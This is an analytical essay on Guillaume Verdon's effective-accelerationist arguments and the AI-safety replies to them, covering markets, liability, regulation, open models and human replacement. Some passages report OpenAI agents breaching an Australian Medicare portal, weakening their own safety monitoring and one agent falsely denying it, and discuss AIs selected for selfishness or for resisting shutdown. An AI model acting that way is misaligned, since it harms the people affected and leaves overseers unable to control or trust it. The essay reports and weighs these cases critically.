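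METR did not test his other argument, that mastering the physical world takes many samples, either from nature or from simulations that need a lot of computation. He said that acquiring information takes a minimum amount of computation and energy, and that this "keeps things in check" (2:25:09). The minimum energy is tiny. Erasing one bit of memory at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. The main constraints are laboratories, materials and the time experiments take. Those could well slow an AI trying to build nanobots, as Verdon says, and a fast takeoff in software would not remove them at once. But an AI would not need nanobots to break into computers or manipulate people.

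### Markets, dogs and selfish machines

Verdon agrees that AI should be reliable, and expects customers to insist on it. He said that "whoever deploys an AI system" should be liable for what it does (0:36:57), so businesses will refuse to buy systems that could get them sued. He compared this selection by customers to the way people turned wolves into dogs. A model stays in use as long as someone pays to run it, and people pay for models that are useful to them, so he argued that over time this should produce "highly aligned AI" (0:55:01).

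Fridman presented Verdon with the opposing view from Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, also sees AI development as evolution, but he expects it to go badly. He argues that natural selection works on anything that varies and competes, and that it tends to favour the selfish. An AI agent that pursues its own interests with little regard for humans may persist better than one that holds back. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at humans' expense, whatever the AI intends. Even an AI that helps its makers build a smarter but less understandable successor counts as selfish in this sense, because humans lose some control.

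The two men therefore disagree about what the market rewards. Verdon answered that humans working with AI are a powerful combination, and that it was not clear to him that AI alone would win. This view is plausible while AI systems need people, but Hendrycks worries about what happens once they no longer do.

The dog comparison also leaves out several things that made breeding work. Breeders controlled which animals reproduced, could see how they behaved, and had thousands of years to correct mistakes. Dogs also never became smarter than their owners. Even with these advantages, breeders who liked flat faces produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe. People select for what they notice and enjoy, and a chatbot that flatters its users may sell better than one that tells them they are wrong.

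Fridman said that markets suffer from poor information, manipulation and bad faith. Verdon replied that this was why people need free speech and freedom of information. But free speech does little when only the company involved knows what happened.

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI later said that in two cases agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one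 agent then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Verdon could fairly say that the market has made models much more reliable in the ordinary sense, since they now finish far longer tasks than they could in 2023. But an agent that finishes tasks very well can still do things nobody asked for. Australia was also not the customer who paid for the agent's work, and buyers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers unless the law holds someone responsible for it.

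Liability is meant to supply that reason, and lawsuits against OpenAI are now testing whether it does. Eight US state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits, and says it has built strong protections for young users, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). These suits give Verdon's account some support, because the threat of damages may make every developer more careful. But governments brought many of them, and all of them came after the alleged harm. Damages also can't deter a company from risking harm that would cost more than everything it owns, and no court would be left to award them after a disaster that killed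 most people.

### Safety as a cover for power

When Fridman asked how much AI safety mattered to e/acc, Verdon said he would support safety work if nobody were doing it, but that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization of power" (2:12:43). He argued that no amount of control will ever be enough, because after 99.9999 per cent safety someone can always ask for another nine, and then for full surveillance. His argument is a fair warning about emergency powers but a weaker prediction about regulation in general, since governments have regulated aircraft for a century without demanding perfect safety or watching everyone.

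Verdon's alternative comes from quantum error correction, in which engineers spread each piece of information across many bits so that damage in one place does not destroy it. He wants AI development to be "fault tolerant" in the same way. He argued that people can be corrupted or bought, so if a few of them control everything, a few failures bring down the whole system. His example was OpenAI's board.

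A simple code illustrates the principle by storing one ordinary bit as three copies and letting the majority decide. If each copy fails independently 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If each fails 60 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 65 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single copy. Verdon made this point to Fridman about quantum engineering, saying that with poor components you are "adding more errors than you remove" (1:29:03). The same caution applies to companies racing one another, which may cut the same corners for the same reasons.

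The analogy fails completely where one faulty part can do the damage alone. If 100 groups each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent, and the careful majority cannot override that group. Spreading AI widely protects people against a dictator but exposes them to the most reckless group. Connor Leahy later argued for limits on open release, and how people judge his argument depends largely on which of these dangers they think is worse.

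Fridman said early on that either slowing down or speeding up AI could centralize power, a point Verdon did not really address. Verdon called for "separation of AI and state" because he feared a "government backed AI cartel" (0:39:47), which he thought would be a target for bad leaders even if good ones ran it. He also supported open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to keep the leading companies from pulling too far ahead.

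#### The four proposals

This fear shaped his response to the proposals Fridman read from *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues later published in Science as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The proposals included auditors, compulsory safety measures, a fixed share of research funding for safety (a third, in the paper), and liability for harms that companies could have foreseen and prevented.

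Verdon's objection to the funding share has some force, since a fixed fraction measures spending rather than results. But his alternative, that firms will spend whatever they need to "perform in the market" (0:39:47), covers only the risks their customers care about. He had already accepted liability, but he would place it on whoever deploys a system, while the proposal places it on tech companies. Under his version, a company that trained an open-weight model would not be liable when someone else deployed it, and that deployer may have no money to pay damages.

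His prediction that auditors would appear without compulsion has partly come true. Anthropic let METR study its research for 11 weeks and interview about 15 employees. But Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Such redactions make a voluntary audit much less useful to outsiders. Compulsory safety measures, which Verdon passed over, would be most restrictive in the cases people fear most.

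#### The executive order

Verdon's main example of overreach was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. He said that the order called open-source language models dual-use technologies that "should be government controlled", and that "everybody needs to register their GPU [graphics processor]" (2:09:59).

The order did use the term "dual-use foundation model", for large models that could pose serious security risks, whether open or closed. It asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of releasing open models' weights, but did not put those models under government control. Companies had to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations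 per second, which would take tens of thousands of the best chips then on sale. A student with a graphics card would have been far below these thresholds. Verdon could reply that the order let the Commerce Department change the thresholds, and a later government might have lowered them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

#### What the states did

States have since passed laws that test the prediction more directly. Verdon expected established firms to write the rules and use them to shut out rivals, which economists call regulatory capture. But the main duties in California's and New York's laws apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident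 reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The heaviest burdens therefore fall on the incumbents, not on students or small start-ups. So far these laws look quite unlike the cartel Verdon feared, though regulatory capture could still happen later through the choice of auditors or lower thresholds.

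Open models have survived too. In late 2026 the best of them are Chinese and trail the leading models by some months. That roughly meets Verdon's condition that open AI "trails not too far behind" (0:43:09), but the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model six months behind can complete tasks about a third as long as the leading models can.

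AI companies' lead is also larger than it appears from their public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post about recursive self-improvement, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have stronger models they have not released, and can run them with perhaps 10,000 times more computing power than the public uses. Verdon was right to worry about a few companies holding this much power, but they gained it through money, chips and secrecy, with very little help from safety law. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand METR's full report on Anthropic, which would use government power to spread knowledge that a company now keeps to itself.

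## How AI-safety commentators answered

Few people on the safety side seem to have answered the episode itself. Hendrycks's objection came up only because Fridman quoted him. Mowshowitz and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, had replied to Verdon's manifesto and X posts about three weeks before the episode. Connor Leahy's debate with Verdon came out five weeks after it. Much of the argument was about whether it would matter if AI replaced humanity, which Fridman had also asked.

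### Whether humanity has to survive

Mowshowitz argued that Verdon supports actions that Verdon thinks would probably kill everyone, and that Verdon is fine with this. He estimated that perhaps 15 per cent of the people who put "e/acc" in their X profiles shared this view. He cited surveys but did not describe them, so the figure is little better than a guess. He thought most of the others wanted people to survive and had not properly thought such scenarios through.

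Yudkowsky doubted that he and Verdon had anything to debate. He thought they agreed about which actions would cause which outcomes, but disagreed about whether the outcome was terrible or good. If he was right, research on AI could not settle the dispute. To disagree with him about facts, Verdon would have to predict that AIs built in almost any way would care about other minds for their own sake, and say that he would stop if he came to doubt it. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay said that they believed this, with some caveats.

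Verdon's defenders in the comments pointed to the manifesto, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in which the founders professed "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Some of them, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists and think consciousness must move to non-biological hardware to reach the stars. They compared attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, and said humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared new branches. But they wanted consciousness to spread, and expected conscious minds to outcompete unfeeling ones.

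This shows that Verdon does not want a universe of unfeeling machines, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz's charge, because a universe of conscious machines and no people would meet every condition in the manifesto. The point about ancestors also does little to answer it, since the Neanderthals had no reason to be glad, as humans can be, that new species branched off.

Two readers raised further objections to the argument from consciousness. One pointed out that the first human-level AI may well not be conscious, so anyone who wants to preserve consciousness has a reason to go slowly. The other thought consciousness probably is an advantage, since evolution produced human abilities through it. This reader doubted that fun or happiness is an advantage, however, so the winning minds could be conscious and miserable.

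A commenter's friend read Verdon more sympathetically, calling e/acc an "alignment by default" philosophy. In the friend's view, Verdon trusts markets to keep AI useful to people, so he does not expect acceleration to kill anyone. If an asteroid killed everyone anyway, he would be glad that conscious machines had survived. The friend added that effective altruists who weigh all minds equally have little basis for objecting. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* also disagrees with Yudkowsky, arguing that the two movements differ mainly in how large they think the risk is.

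Verdon's answers to Fridman fit the sympathetic reading better than they fit Mowshowitz's. When Fridman asked whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans, Verdon said that the most likely future was one where "humans augment themselves with AI" (0:51:49). He expected them to live alongside AI with no biological basis, and thought economic exchange could align that AI with humans, as it already does with companies. He was giving a forecast, though, when Fridman had asked about his concerns. Verdon also said that the world would converge on "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth" (0:53:10). He gave no reason to protect humans if they ceased to be part of that configuration.

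Whatever Verdon privately wants, the safety side can argue that market competition could cause humans to lose control. Suppose he is right that people working with AI now do better than AI alone. The same was true in chess for some years after a computer beat the world champion, but today's chess programs are so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. If other work goes the same way, companies that keep people in charge will lose to companies that don't. This could happen without anyone building a murderous machine, and someone who judges a civilization by its growth would have no reason to object while it was happening.

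Verdon would reply that delay means forgoing benefits. When Fridman asked him for a middle ground between a complete stop and "all systems go", he answered that the market would be cautious by itself. He had just said that the upside was "unimaginable" (0:56:14) and that people owed it to future generations to secure it. Delay does do harm, since people will die of diseases that better technology could have cured. But a ten-year delay postpones the benefits by ten years, while extinction cancels them for everyone who would have lived later. If the enormous number of future people matters most, as Verdon argued, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a long delay.

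Some of his sympathizers deny that a very intelligent AI could be indifferent to people. They reject the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. One commenter answered with a thought experiment in which every superintelligence is kind and one is put in a simulation without its knowledge. Its operators repeatedly ask it to predict what an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would do in the situation outside the simulation. They wipe its memory each time and carry out its predictions, so the system as a whole behaves like a superintelligence with that goal. The thought experiment makes it hard to call such a system impossible, but it is not evidence that ordinary training would produce one.

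### The debate with Connor Leahy

Verdon had not always been willing to debate critics. He and @bayeslord discussed safety with Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI, on Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). But according to Mowshowitz, he later backed out of a debate with Hendrycks, and he turned down one with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel after accusing Patel of wanting to promote dubious cryptocurrencies.

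Verdon did go through with the debate against Leahy, who knew the case for openness from co-founding EleutherAI, a group that released some of the first large open language models. According to Modern CTO, Leahy then founded the safety company Conjecture, which he led until 2026, and is now US director of the campaign group ControlAI. The debate, MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), came out on 3 February and lasted about three hours.

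The discussion opened with whether any technology should be banned and soon turned to leaded petrol. Refiners added lead from the 1920s because it stopped engines knocking. The exhaust harmed children's brains, but companies kept selling leaded petrol for half a century until governments stepped in. This is a hard case for Verdon's view that customers select for safe products, because drivers liked a product that harmed other people.

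The two then discussed an imaginary method for collapsing the vacuum. In some theories, empty space is only temporarily stable, and a large enough disturbance could set off a change that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Almost nobody would want such a method published, and anyone who opposes publishing it accepts that some knowledge is too dangerous to share. The remaining disagreement is over whether AI comes close to being that dangerous.

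The designs of the F-16 fighter jet, discussed for nearly ten minutes in the debate, are a less fanciful test of openness. A defender of openness can say that publishing them would do little harm, because a reader would still need an aircraft factory, jet engines and trained pilots. An AI model's weights, however, are the finished product, and anyone with enough computing power can run them. The F-16 comparison therefore understates the risk of releasing a dangerous model, though the same ease of copying is a benefit when the model is harmless.

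The dispute about openness also depends on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In a later interview on Manifold, Verdon said the antidote to misuse was better AI protecting every system, from computer networks to human bodies. This is plausible for software, where a company can patch millions of machines in a day, but less reassuring for biology, where a new virus could spread worldwide before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine, however quickly an AI designed it.

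Verdon made a major concession on whether physics can ground values. Mowshowitz recorded that Verdon briefly but clearly admitted he valued other things besides free energy and growth for their own sake, which means those other values could sometimes outweigh growth. Leahy acknowledged that he and Verdon had similar pictures of how the world works. Mowshowitz agreed, and thought Verdon had asked Leahy several excellent questions that still lack good answers.

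Verdon and Leahy spent 36 minutes on institutions, longer than on any other topic. MLStreetTalk summarizes Verdon as warning about over-legislation and centralized control in existing institutions, while Leahy argued that society has to put bounds on competition. Their positions are closer than they seem, because Verdon's own remedy for dangerous AI is legal liability. Liability works only if a court, backed by the state's power to use force, can take money from a company that refuses to pay.

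### The quarrel afterwards

In his detailed notes on the debate, Mowshowitz described three versions of Verdon. He agreed with the first on a great deal and said he could happily work with him. The second kept switching between modest claims and much stronger ones, saying in effect "all we are asking for is" something reasonable, then asking for far more a few minutes later. The third, the Beff Jezos persona on X, whom Mowshowitz called a lying troll, did not appear in the debate.

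Verdon complained that Leahy had been grandstanding in their debate. Mowshowitz partly agreed. He said the first two hours had examined Verdon's positions much more than Leahy's, and that a few of Leahy's questions sounded like traps, though he thought they had a clear purpose. He was much less patient with the accusation, which Verdon took up on X, that Leahy had called for violence. Leahy had mentioned force while explaining why competition needs bounds. Mowshowitz read this as the ordinary idea that the state keeps a monopoly on violence so that nobody else uses it, but he still called the remark a tactical error. During the debate, Verdon had told Leahy the remark was a mistake but had shown no real alarm, which makes the later accusation hard to take at face value.

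Some people on the safety side worried about their own side's conduct. A LessWrong commenter under the review felt that a tribal, culture-war mood was setting in on the forum too, and suggested correcting bad arguments against e/acc as readily as bad arguments against AI safety. Another cited the film *Don't Look Up* as a lesson in how scientists should behave on television, and a third downvoted that comment for treating fiction as evidence. Someone else disliked Leahy's combative public manner and doubted that it helped. Earlier, a reader commenting under the December essay thought Mowshowitz had made a basic mistake about Verdon's position despite spending a long time on him, and blamed the tone of the fight.

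### What Verdon said in 2026

Verdon later gave a long interview to Steve Hsu and the film-makers John Greer and Lei Huang for the documentary *Machine God*. They recorded it at Manifest, a conference in Berkeley, and Hsu released it on Manifold as *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, which was online by 2 July 2026. Most of the philosophy is the same as in 2023, but Verdon is franker about replacement.

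Hsu told Verdon that some people are attached to their "ape body" and feel that nothing could compensate them if humans disappeared. Verdon replied that evolution had selected for that feeling, and urged people to step back and look at the whole. He said humans might stay as they are and die out, change their genes with AI's help, merge with machines, or share the universe with machines that have no tie to them. He was "at peace with all these paths happening". He hoped for a partnership that would benefit both humans and machines, and also wanted people to think about how human culture could help machines survive.

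Those remarks fit Mowshowitz's description of Verdon better than anything Verdon told Fridman. He does apply the view to himself. He would upload his mind to a computer, and he said he doesn't need to live for ever. But accepting his own death does not give him the right to accept everyone else's.

Verdon also said that existing AI systems have little or no interest in self-preservation, because they start up, do some work from notes and shut down. If that changed, they might want to persist, and threatening to unplug them would then provoke a conflict. This is awkward for Verdon because his own theory is that competition favours whatever is best at persisting, so he should expect companies and users to end up unintentionally with AIs that try to stay on. Hendrycks had argued much the same.

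Verdon's slogan has become "Accelerate or die". Hsu imagined a world split between a region that slows AI down and one that develops it without restraint, and both men thought the second would dominate. Many people who worry about AI would agree, and this is why they want an international agreement, since no country can safely slow down alone. Verdon and Hsu answered that any such agreement would need a world government controlling every computer, and that power-seekers would capture it. That danger is serious, but they considered only no limits or total control, and overlooked the option of limiting only the few largest data centres.

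Verdon's account of what is good has shifted. He still called captured free energy a better measure of progress than happiness, and dismissed suffering as "not even an objective thing" in physics. Pleasure and pain, he argued, are only noisy signals of whether an organism will persist. On that view a dying patient's pain, which can no longer aid survival, would hardly count. Yet he also argued against centralized AI on the grounds that it would cause a lot of suffering. Near the end he named a different "ultimate good", a civilization's total intelligence, which he calculates as the power it uses times the intelligence it gets from each watt. By this measure a more efficient chip now counts as progress in its own right, but whether the intelligence feels anything still doesn't count.

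He had a better example of hyperstition than in 2023. He said that people who feared AI had described human-level machines so vividly that company founders set out to build them, then recruited the worried people to help. Greer had found people at the conference who admitted this and regretted having pushed AI forward. But fear of an outcome can also prevent it. Alarm about the ozone layer led governments to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it.

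Verdon told Greer that he used to favour pure decentralization but now thinks some balance is important. He argued that because so little information can reach the top of a large system, the top should send down only a few simple controls, as the US central bank does when it sets a single interest rate. He could imagine some regulation of AI along those lines, but said that none of the current proposals had the right scope and that "no regulation is best" until people understand how the technology works. Leahy's side would say that this lack of understanding is a reason not to build it yet.

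Verdon also said that because X rewards polarization, as he had told Fridman, he felt his character there had to argue the exact opposite of the prevailing view, wherever he himself stood between safety and unrestrained acceleration. He saw this as a war for space in people's minds, because opinion shapes policy, and thought his side had won for now. Readers of the account were therefore often getting a counterweight to other people's opinions. Mowshowitz had guessed something like this in 2023, when he called e/acc the "Waluigi" of effective altruism, after the Nintendo character who is a spiteful inversion of Luigi.

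Near the end, Greer asked Verdon whether he would want China to continue or pause too if the United States paused frontier AI. Verdon did not say which he would prefer, but said that even if the two countries made a deal, they would secretly break it because there was too much to gain.
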